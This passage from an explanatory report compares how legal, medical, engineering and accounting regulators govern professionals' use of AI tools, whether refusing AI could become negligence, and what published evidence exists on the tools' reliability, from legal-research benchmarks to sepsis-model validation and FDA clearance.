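Guidance for British accountants outside audit is less advanced. CCAB, a committee of the main UK and Irish accountancy bodies, put its *Draft statement to the accountancy profession* (2026) out for consultation in June. According to Ross Martin's *CCAB weighs in on ethical AI use*, the draft would require accountants to limit what an AI agent may do by itself and to have a "kill switch" to stop it.

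### American tax practitioners

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) adopted a rule on tools before most professions had written anything about generative AI. Section 1.4 of its tax standards, which took effect on January 1, 2024, tells members to use professional judgment and care whenever they rely on a tool, according to The Tax Adviser, the institute's tax magazine. The standards bind AICPA members, and many state boards of accountancy have made some or all of them a condition of a licence.

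The Tax Adviser's *Tax ethical standards in data protection and reliance on tools* explains that the section lists AI as a tool, along with tax software and research libraries. Members who use a tool must still meet their other professional duties. The Tax Adviser's *SSTS 1.4* describes the section as designed to allow some reliance on tools and to help define how much is reasonable. American tax accountants can therefore cite a standard that permits reasonable reliance in their defence, whereas engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador have a rule that software is no defence.

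The standard gives little detail on what makes reliance reasonable. When the AICPA proposed it, The Tax Adviser's *Proposed AICPA tax standards address new concerns* described a duty of care in "selecting and using" a tool. The adopted sentence mentions only relying on one. The duty to select carefully probably still applies, since a member could hardly rely with care on a badly chosen tool, but members have to infer it. For work outside tax, the existing duties of competence, due care and confidentiality in the AICPA's general code apply to AI, as the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy* noted in August 2026.

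The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has more direct power over tax practitioners. Its Office of Professional Responsibility enforces Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS, and can discipline those who break them. On June 24, 2026, the office issued an alert, *Introductory Guidelines for Responsible AI Use in Federal Tax Practice*. It states that duties of competence, diligence and confidentiality "remain unchanged" (quoted in Bramwell, 2026, *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals*).

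Practitioners are fully responsible for the accuracy of AI-assisted work and must keep their fees reasonable, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use in tax* (2026). In the misconduct cases the alert cites, courts had sanctioned lawyers for using generative AI.

Under Circular 230, a practitioner is presumed to have been diligent in relying on another person's work if she took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. These steps resemble choosing, overseeing and testing a tool. But the presumption refers to a "person", so a practitioner who had tested an AI product thoroughly could offer the tests as evidence of diligence but could not claim the presumption.

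### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

The best-known AI failure at an accountancy firm happened in its consulting work. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

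Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed in the new version that its team had used a generative AI model. In October 2025 the firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

Anyone could have caught these errors by looking up the references, as in the court cases about invented citations. The firm's certification of audit tools would not necessarily have helped, because ISQM 1 covers audits and related assurance work but not ordinary consulting. The ethics code does cover consulting, and its new technology provisions had applied to members of Australian accountancy bodies since January 1, 2025. Any member who worked on the report therefore had to determine whether the model's output was appropriate for a document that a government would use to judge its welfare system.

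## How do the four duties compare, and can refusing AI breach them?

All four professions hold members answerable for work they do with AI, but they ask for very different things before a member first uses a tool. The contrast is clearest between the ABA's Opinion 512, the FSMB policy, the PEGNL guideline, and IESBA's code read with ISQM 1, the quality standard for audit firms.

| | Lawyers (ABA) | Physicians (FSMB) | Engineers (PEGNL) | Accountants (IESBA) |
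|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who carries the duty** | The lawyer, including those who manage firms | The physician; hospitals should help | The engineer and the firm | The accountant; also the firm in audits |
| **Understanding required** | Reasonable grasp of what the tool can and cannot do | Design, training data and outputs | Enough to evaluate suitability, accuracy and limitations | Enough to explain the tool and judge its fit, or access to an expert |
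| **Evidence named** | Terms of use and privacy policy | Performance reports from whoever selected the tool | Tests against known answers; checks on the vendor | Testing for the purpose, past experience, inputs and controls, with no minimum |
| **If nobody can inspect the tool** | No separate rule | A "reasonable interpretation" of the output | Closer independent review of outputs | Find an expert, apply a safeguard or decline |
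| **What to record** | Nothing specific about the choice of tool | How the physician used the result; reasons for departing from it | Tool, version, role, validation steps and sources | Nothing specific to AI in the code; UK audit guidance covers version, role and suitability |
| **How binding** | Advisory, but interprets a rule most states have adopted in some form | Optional guidance for state boards | Regulator's guideline; departing from it can lead to discipline | Binding once a country or professional body adopts it |

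### Why the codes differ

Regulators' differing power over firms probably explains most of the differences between the duties. PEGNL issues permits to companies as well as licences to engineers, so it can require a company to set up quality checks on AI output, audit its AI systems regularly and deal with employees who ignore the guideline. ISQM 1 sets similar requirements for audit firms. American state bars mostly license individuals, and medical boards have no power over the hospitals that buy clinical software.

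The FSMB gives this reason when it warns boards not to regulate what is outside their purview. For the other professions it is an inference, although English practice supports it. The SRA authorises law firms, so it could examine Garfield.Law's system in advance.

Engineers' long experience with software that does calculations also seems to matter. Engineers and Geoscientists BC explicitly based its AI checks on its older guidance for design programs. Lawyers' software mostly found documents for them to read, so bar associations had little reason to ask whether its conclusions were correct. That explanation does not appear in the legal guidance, but it would account for why Opinion 512 asks so little about accuracy.

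It fits medicine less well. Physicians have relied on laboratory machines and risk scores for decades, yet the FSMB does not ask them to test an AI tool themselves. One likely reason is that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before sale, while no comparable agency reviews legal research tools. The FSMB comes close to giving this reason when it notes that boards are limited in their ability to directly regulate AI as a device, and names the FDA among the agencies still exploring the extent of their authority.

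But prior review may reassure physicians more than it should. The Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) that the marks showing a device meets European or British requirements give much weaker assurance than drug approval does. A general-purpose chatbot on a physician's phone may have had no medical review.

How easily an output can be checked only partly explains the differences between the duties. It fits the strict rules on legal citations, which are much easier to check than a diagnosis. But engineers face the heaviest testing requirements, even though they can often recalculate a result by hand. If ease of checking were the main influence, physicians would face them instead. Ease of checking seems to determine how professionals are expected to review outputs, while power over firms has more to do with whether anyone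 must test the tool.

Some of the contrast may be due to timing. PEGNL approved its guideline two years after the FSMB's policy, so it could build on other professions' work. Its listed resources include that policy and a generative AI playbook from the Law Society of Alberta. IESBA, however, finished its eight factors in 2023, before any of the others.

### One summarising tool under four codes

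Suppose a company sells a language-model tool that summarizes a 900-page file in two pages. The company publishes its terms of use and the product's intended use, but no error rate. A lawyer wants to use it on an opponent's documents, a physician on a new patient's records, an engineer on decades of reports about a dam, and an accountant on a client's loan agreements. The danger in each case is that the summary leaves out a crucial page.

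The lawyer can start soonest. Opinion 512 requires her to find out who could see the documents and whether the tool will learn from them, and to get the client's informed consent if it will. She also needs a reasonable understanding of the tool's limits, but the opinion doesn't require her to find or measure an error rate. If she wants to rely on the summaries without rereading the files, testing the tool on a few files she already knows would help to justify that.

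The physician needs to know about the tool's design, training data and outputs, and the security of the patient's information. The FSMB also expects her to make reasonable efforts to identify bias before using the tool in patient care, and to get the patient's consent. If her hospital chose the tool, it should give her a performance report. Since the developer has published no error rate, the hospital may have to produce its own figures. If the hospital does not, the physician cannot fully meet the FSMB's expectations, although her state board may not have adopted them.

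PEGNL requires the most work. The engineer has to read the documentation, get training if she needs it, and test the tool on files whose contents she already knows. She might take an old dam report, mark every leak it records, and count how many appear in the tool's summary. Then she could move the worst leak to an appendix and try again. She must write down what she tested and what she found.

The missing error rate would therefore not stop the engineer, because her own tests would give her a rough one. A vendor that has documented no limitations is a bigger obstacle, because she must show that the vendor has published the tool's limitations and known biases, and her own tests can't show this. Her firm must also have a policy on approved tools. If the summary will influence the project's results, timing or cost, she must tell the client and make sure the client's consent is informed.

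For the accountant, the answer depends on what she wants to do with the summary. Under IESBA's code, the factors include how much she will rely on it and whether anyone has tested the tool for that purpose. She could reasonably use an untested summary to decide which loan agreements to read first. Before copying the loan conditions from it into the published accounts, she would need either to have the tool tested or to read the agreements herself. In an audit, her firm would be responsible for making sure the tool was appropriate before she started.

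None of the four documents rules out a product because its error rate is unknown, and none sets a maximum rate. An engineer who finds that the tool misses one leak in twenty has followed the guideline so far, but she still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable for a dam.

### What the codes say about refusing

Any of these professionals could instead read the file without the tool. None of the four documents makes that alone a breach, but several professional bodies have suggested that refusing to use AI could become one.

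In 2024, the ABA's ethics committee thought it conceivable that lawyers would eventually have to use generative AI to complete certain tasks competently, if the tools continued to develop and became more widely available. The committee already expects lawyers to know about the AI tools relevant to their work, so that any decision not to use them is informed.

The FSMB warns that a physician who underappreciates what AI can do may not take "full advantage of the tools that can improve patient outcomes", but also that over-reliance can lead to misdiagnosis and a loss of skill. The Oregon Medical Board also warns its licensees against relying too heavily on AI, but recommends becoming fluent in relevant AI tools to keep pace with a rising standard of care. The recommendation is only advice, but if the board is right about the standard, a physician who practises exactly as she did five years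 ago could fall below it.

Under APEGA's guidance, an engineer in Alberta who lacks the competence to use AI tools must not use them. But APEGA's ethics guideline also requires professionals to "maintain knowledge about or gain competence in" emerging technologies within their area of practice. The "or" means that a cautious engineer can comply by knowing what the tools do without learning to operate them, but she can't comply by ignoring them.

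That is fairly close to the ABA's position. Both bodies leave room for a professional to decide against AI after considering it, but much less room for one who has never considered it.

### The British statement on liability for not using AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has given the most detailed recent account of liability for not using AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports it. The taskforce published its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* on July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not law. But according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this one may well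 carry weight in court.

The taskforce treats AI like any other tool. A professional breaches the duty of care by not using it if "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" should have used it in that context, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. A court would decide this from any guidance by professional bodies and expert evidence on what competent professionals do.

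Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples of professionals not using or recommending AI. In the first, a radiologist does not use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. In the second, an auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among similar transactions too numerous for people to review one by one. In the third, a solicitor with large volumes of documents does not advise the client to consider an AI-assisted review tool.

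These examples are narrower than the headlines about them. The radiologist's tool is already known to work and to be affordable. The auditor has no realistic manual alternative. The solicitor's failure is in advising the client, who could still say no after hearing the advice. The radiologist example also leaves out who buys the tool. An employed radiologist rarely controls the budget, so if not having the tool was unreasonable, the hospital seems a more natural defendant.

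The taskforce's statement also lists failures that could make the use of AI negligent, including inadequate due diligence, particularly on a new or untested supplier, and too little testing for the task. A solicitor who bought the first document-review product she saw, because she feared being sued for having none, could instead be negligent for choosing it carelessly.

### When would a physician have to use a better tool?

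English law gives doctors who decline to use AI a fairly strong defence. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that *Bolam* will remain central. So a radiologist who reads scans unaided is probably safe while many respected colleagues do the same, unless a court finds their reasons no longer make sense.

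Courts have sometimes reached that conclusion about older technology. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999), in which a general practitioner had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital for tests. The court did not accept the small chance of serious harm as a logical reason to omit them. Someone could argue that it is likewise no reason to omit a cheap second reading by a well-tested AI system.

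Berz nevertheless argues that better average performance cannot create a duty to use AI. A system might improve results overall while doing worse for patients with rare conditions or from groups underrepresented in its training data. It might also outperform the average doctor but not the particular doctor in the case.

The point about patients is stronger, because a physician whose patient differs from those the tool was tested on has a specific reason to doubt the tool. The point about doctors is harder to accept, because negligence law holds everyone to the standard of a reasonable member of the profession, as Berz explains in the same article. An exceptional radiologist could perhaps prove that she outperforms the software, but most could not, and the law usually starts from the average radiologist.

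Individual differences matter more to causation. A claimant must show that the tool would probably have changed the outcome, and Clyde & Co warns that it may be hard to reproduce the output that appropriate use of AI would have generated. The difficulty probably varies by product. An expert could run a stored scan through the version of an imaging system on sale at the time, but with a chatbot the parties would have to argue about what the doctor would have typed.

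Berz would recognise a duty to use an AI tool only if it has regulatory approval, an endorsement from a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and enough transparency for clinicians to judge its scope and limits. NICE assesses whether a product works well enough in practice to be worth its cost, which initial approval does not establish. If a tool met all three conditions, a clinician who did not use it would have to explain why. Good reasons would include an unusual patient or a patient's refusal, but not "mere unease".

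This is a workable test, and it resembles how others expect liability to develop in the United States. In Bloomberg Tax's *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, Brian Anderson, who heads the nonprofit Coalition for Health AI, said that providers could face claims for harm caused by not using AI once professional groups write it into their standard-of-care guidelines. The weakness of relying on endorsement is that it can be slow. If a committee takes two years to approve a tool that finds more cancers, patients lose the benefit in the meantime and have little legal ground to complain.

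### Is AI good enough for a duty to use it?

No court appears to have held a professional liable for failing to use AI, and recent decisions still concern its misuse. In March 2026 a divided federal appeals court reprimanded the Pennsylvania lawyer Daniel Pallen for filing briefs with erroneous AI citations that he had neither read nor verified. The court treated this as a failure of competent representation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Cites Lack of Competent Representation in AI Misuse Case* (2026). In England, the law firm Pinsent Masons came under scrutiny in *Cork v Smith* (2026) after a young lawyer relied on incorrect AI research, as Mondaq reports.

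The absence of rulings on not using AI is weak evidence about what the law requires. A patient whose doctor read a scan unaided may never learn that software could have caught the tumour. Courts also decide cases years after the events, so decisions published in 2026 partly reflect what tools could do in 2024.

Commentators disagree on whether expectations have already got ahead of the evidence. The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* argues that medicine normally waits for proof before a technology becomes standard, but that AI is reversing the order. Sara Gerke, a law professor who advised the committee behind the FSMB's policy, thinks the legal standard of care may already be moving faster than most physicians realise, according to Physicians Practice (2026).

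There is fairly good evidence that AI outperforms experts at some tasks. Berz cites a Google Health system that read mammograms better than experts as early as 2020, and a 2025 international study in which AI detected ovarian cancer on ultrasound better than expert examiners. Microsoft's diagnostic system was up to 85% accurate on case studies, while experienced physicians were less than a quarter as accurate.

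Berz also cites research in which hospital prediction models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. That is a good reason to distrust those models, but not to reject a mammogram reader or the general-purpose models of late 2026. Similarly, success with mammograms would not oblige a physician to let AI set insulin doses, so any duty to use AI will have to develop one task at a time.

Refusing AI is most likely to become a breach first in document review and certain kinds of image reading. "AI isn't good enough yet" is already a weak general excuse in those areas, so a professional who refuses a tool needs a more specific reason, such as a supplier that will not disclose the tool's limitations, a trial that went badly, or a client who objects. Compliance work can also be a reason. Berz notes that the National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for adopting an AI system,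 20 of them legally necessary. A large hospital could spread that work over thousands of scans, but a small clinic might reasonably decide to wait.

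## What published evidence is there on the reliability of professional AI tools?

A professional who wants a specific reason to adopt or refuse an AI tool usually has to start with other people's tests. Academic researchers, testing companies, government agencies, developers and auditors all publish information about these tools, but they measure different things, and some don't measure accuracy at all.

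### A 2024 test of legal research tools

By early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, were selling AI tools. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieving real documents cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company had published evidence for these claims.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database. Eighty of the questions were general legal research, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for a simple fact such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The researchers registered the questions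 publicly in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. This definition covers much more than invented cases. LexisNexis, by contrast, could call its citations hallucination-free because each one linked to a real document, even if the document contradicted the answer.

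Under the broader definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. With 202 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 17% is about five points either way, so the gap between Westlaw and the other two is probably real.

A tool with a low hallucination rate was not always useful. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, because it drew only on articles by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer is more likely to include something false. A lawyer has to find even a single false sentence, which is a reason to fail the whole answer for it, though a vendor might call that unfair.

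A quick check would not have caught some of the errors. Westlaw's tool described a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, as holding the opposite of what the court held. It also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so even a lawyer who looked up every citation could have missed the error.

Magesh and colleagues graded omissions more leniently, counting an answer as correct if it was accurate but only partly addressed the question. A tool that listed six real cases but missed two that went against the client could therefore have scored as accurate, even though this is the failure that an incomplete database causes.

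The researchers tested the products between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after they finished testing the old one. The 17% and 33% error rates are therefore too old to apply to products on sale in December 2026.

University researchers ran the study, and vendors had no say in the questions but controlled access to their tools. Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test its main Westlaw tool and agreed only after the first results came out. If a lawyer can't find an independent test of a product, the vendor may have refused to allow one.

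### Newer comparisons and the vendors missing from them

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, has since published the best-known comparisons of legal products. Its first report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents and building chronologies, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that lawyers working without AI still did better than the AI tools at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the federal database of company filings.

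The follow-up, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, came out in October 2025. It compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers from an American firm. Large law firms contributed the 200 questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, citation quality 40%, and clarity and suitability 10%.

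The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was accurate on 80% of the questions, about the same as the legal products, but the legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on citations. This gives some support to the ABA committee's suggestion that a tool built for lawyers may need less checking, though only of its citations.

The winning margins reported in the study are hard to reconcile with its overall scores. Vals AI reports that AI beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' average lead where they did better was 9 points. Across all the questions, that would put AI about 21 points ahead, but the overall scores put it only 5 to 9 points ahead. Unless Vals AI calculated the margins on some other basis, the overall scores are safer to use.

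The lawyers scored 69%, but they received fewer scores of zero than the AI products did. Vals AI thinks their shorter answers often lost marks for leaving out elements of the model answer, though a client might have preferred some of those answers.

The study shows less about how well the products find sources. Vals AI told each product which jurisdiction to search, because some have filters, and acknowledges that this may not have fully tested their sourcing. Scores fell by an average of 14 points on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Each product got one prompt and no follow-up. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* describes most of the questions as direct ones with a single answer that a person can research in under an hour, so a lawyer with a novel point of law would learn fairly little from the results.

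The bigger limitation is that Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's approval and lets the vendor withdraw it at any time before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to the research study, and vLex agreed to take part but then withdrew, according to the copy of LawNext's article in Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) also reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public.

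Vendors with poor results have a strong reason to withdraw, so the products with published scores may be better than the market as a whole. Withdrawal does not distort the scores of the products that remain, but lawyers who use the most popular products get no score for them. Vals AI also discloses that one or more of the participants are its customers. It therefore has a commercial reason to keep its entry rules acceptable to vendors, although this does not make the grading unsound, particularly since the graders worked blind.

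The answers date from July 2025, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted that vendors would object, even at publication, that the data were old. There are newer results for the underlying models. On October 28, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score, 75%, on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* page, which covers a wide range of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models in October all scored about 88%, within 0.3 points of one another.

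A lawyer could reasonably conclude from this that immigration advice from even the best model needs checking. But a legal product adds a database, hidden instructions and its own search method to a model, and any of these can make the answers better or worse. A lawyer choosing between two research products this month therefore has recent scores for models the products may use, but only old scores, or none, for the products themselves.

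### How Epic's sepsis model performed in other hospitals

Medicine has a stronger tradition of external validation, which means testing a tool on data or cases from outside the setting where its developer built and tested it. The best-known example involves a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals.

Researchers usually evaluate a sepsis prediction model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

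Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version, based on studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies with a total of 922,754 patients and found 0.65. Physicians who relied on Epic's figures would have thought the model considerably better than it generally was.

The independent results varied widely around the average, and nearly all of that variation came from real differences between the settings rather than from chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Epic's figure was therefore accurate for some hospitals and badly wrong for others, and a physician could not tell from it whether it applied to her own.

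Developers' figures are sometimes closer to independent results. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, the same meta-analysis found a combined score of 0.70, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site. But three of the five independent studies had significant risks of bias, so the closeness may be partly luck.

Epic has since released a second version of the sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems, and its scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This is a large improvement, so the first version's record is no longer a good reason to dismiss the product. But the researchers also found that performance varied widely between institutions and that staff had to deal with a great many alerts, few of which were correct. They advise each hospital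 to validate the model locally.

A model that predicts sepsis can rank patients well by risk and still raise mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis. A model correctly flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 30% of its alarms are right. At a second hospital, where only 20 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same model raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Only about 14% of its alarms are right, so a physician there has much less reason to act on one.

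Hospitals also choose the threshold score that triggers the alarm, so two hospitals can run the same model and give their physicians quite different tools. The independent studies of the first version used three different thresholds.

Published results also depend on how researchers evaluate the model. The model keeps updating each patient's score during a stay, and many researchers have used only the highest score. That score can look like a success even if it peaked after the physician had already recognised the sepsis. Before relying on a published figure, a physician should check whether the researchers counted only warnings that came early enough to be useful.

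### What a randomised trial adds

An accurate prediction does not necessarily help the patient, because the physician may ignore it or already know the result. A randomised trial can test whether care improves. In Sweden's MASAI trial, more than 105,000 women had their mammograms read either in the usual way by two radiologists or with AI support. Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that the AI-supported readings found 29% more cancers without a significant increase in false positives, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

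This trial is about the best evidence available for any professional AI tool. It tested physicians using the tool as they would in practice. However, it covered only one product in one country's screening programme, where two radiologists already read each scan. The results are encouraging for clinics that use a different product or a single reader, but those clinics can't use them to estimate their own error rates.

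Trials of this size are expensive and take years, and public bodies or charities often fund them. Few vendors of legal or accounting software would have reason to fund one.

### What FDA clearance requires

The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The developer pays a fee and supplies the evidence, which often does not have to include a clinical trial. A test on stored scans may be enough.

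To clear a product, the FDA compares it with an older one and looks at some evidence for a stated use. Clearance does not establish that the product works on a particular clinic's scanners and patients.

Researchers have found large gaps in the public evidence on AI medical devices. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined the public records of 903 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices. They found clinical performance studies reported for 56% of the devices. Another 24% had records stating that no such study had been done. Fewer than a third of the reported studies gave separate results for men and women. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised devices and found none for 43%.

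When a device has no published study, a physician has nothing to compare with her own patients. The device may still be good, because the developer may have given the FDA data that the agency kept confidential. But the FSMB expects her to know about a tool's training data and outputs, and she cannot learn enough about them from a clearance letter alone.

The FDA does not review all clinical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises a clinician is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that it does not analyse medical images and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Nonalgorithmic states that many of the decision-support tools inside electronic health records fall outside the FDA's review. General-purpose chatbots usually do too, because their makers do not sell them for diagnosis.

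The exemption assumes that the physician can check the advice. That is reasonable for a program that shows which drug interaction triggered a warning and cites the guideline. It is much less convincing if she has thirty seconds for each alert, because the law has then replaced the agency's review with one that hardly takes place.

### The American rule on "source attributes"

A developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else, and it may publish some of that knowledge in a short document called a "model card". The card typically states what the model is for, what data the developer trained it on, how the developer tested it and where it performs badly. Most model cards are voluntary, and the developer chooses what to include.

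American law went further for one group of clinical tools. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. The attributes include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for monitoring it. The California Attorney General compared them to a nutrition label in a February 2026 letter (California Attorney General (2026)). The rule had a very wide reach because more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

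The label could be incomplete, but the software had to indicate when information for certain attributes was not available, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. A developer could therefore comply without an external validation, as long as the software showed that this information was missing. This was still useful because a hospital could see that nobody had tested the tool elsewhere and ask why.

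The requirement is due to end in about three weeks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* report to Congress. ONC had first proposed to cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule cuts only 14, but it still removes the source attributes.

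HTI-5 also ends the duty to manage these tools' risks. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that federal certification under the old rule covered how developers monitored model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that lighter requirements in general will bring more developers into the market and give providers more choice. One reason it gives for removing the labels is that clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. This is probably true, but it isn't a very good reason to remove them, because clinicians may not be their main readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters said the real readers were the hospital staff who buy and govern the tools. Hospitals can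 still demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts. A large hospital network may well get them, but a two-physician practice has little bargaining power.

The loss is limited, because the label contained the developer's own figures, and Epic's figures for its first sepsis model would have looked reassuring there. A label is most useful for judging whether a tool suits the work. If it shows that the training data came only from adults, for example, a paediatrician knows to look for another tool, however good the accuracy figure is.

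### What public records of use can show

Records of a tool in use provide another kind of evidence. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, released government records, obtained through a lawsuit, about WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether the programme will pay for certain treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. In the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

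Human reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The records show how much of the work still depended on the reviewers, which no benchmark would have revealed. The share they approved is not the AI's error rate, though, because a cautious system may pass doubtful cases to a person by design. Such evidence rarely becomes public, and it took a lawsuit to obtain these records.

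### Europe's instructions for use

The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on developers of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 13 requires them to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its limitations, and the level of accuracy against which they tested it, including the metrics. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how it performs for particular groups of people. Opinion 512 and the IESBA code leave professionals to find accuracy figures and their metrics for themselves.

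Professionals will have to wait for this information because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Even then, many professional tools will fall outside the duty. The Act's list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not the same kind of tool used in a private law firm. It also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so some engineers will benefit. An accountant's tax research assistant would probably not be on the list. As with the American label, the developer produces the figures.

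### What certificates and security reports measure

Vendors often answer questions about reliability with a certificate. For ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard among PEGNL's minimum tests, an auditor from a certification body checks whether the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for fixing problems. The auditor doesn't test how often the product makes mistakes.

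A SOC 2 report also doesn't establish whether an AI tool's answers are accurate. An independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". In practice, processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and as intended. A language model can receive a lease intact, process it on schedule, return a summary to the right user and still state the wrong rent.

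In both cases the vendor pays the auditor and decides what the audit covers. A certificate may apply to only one product or one part of the company, so a buyer should read the scope. A lawyer who has to find out who could see her client's documents will learn more from a good SOC 2 report than from any benchmark, but such reports don't help her decide whether to believe the tool's answers.

Britain's audit regulator accepts independent assurance opinions on vendors' tools. These may be more informative because they cover whether a tool works as intended, but their value depends on what the vendor intended and how the assurance provider tested the tool.

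### Engineering and accountancy

Published evidence on particular tasks is much thinner in engineering and accountancy. No engineering study appears to have tested named commercial products on realistic design tasks and published their error rates, as the Stanford study and the Vals AI reports did for legal tools.

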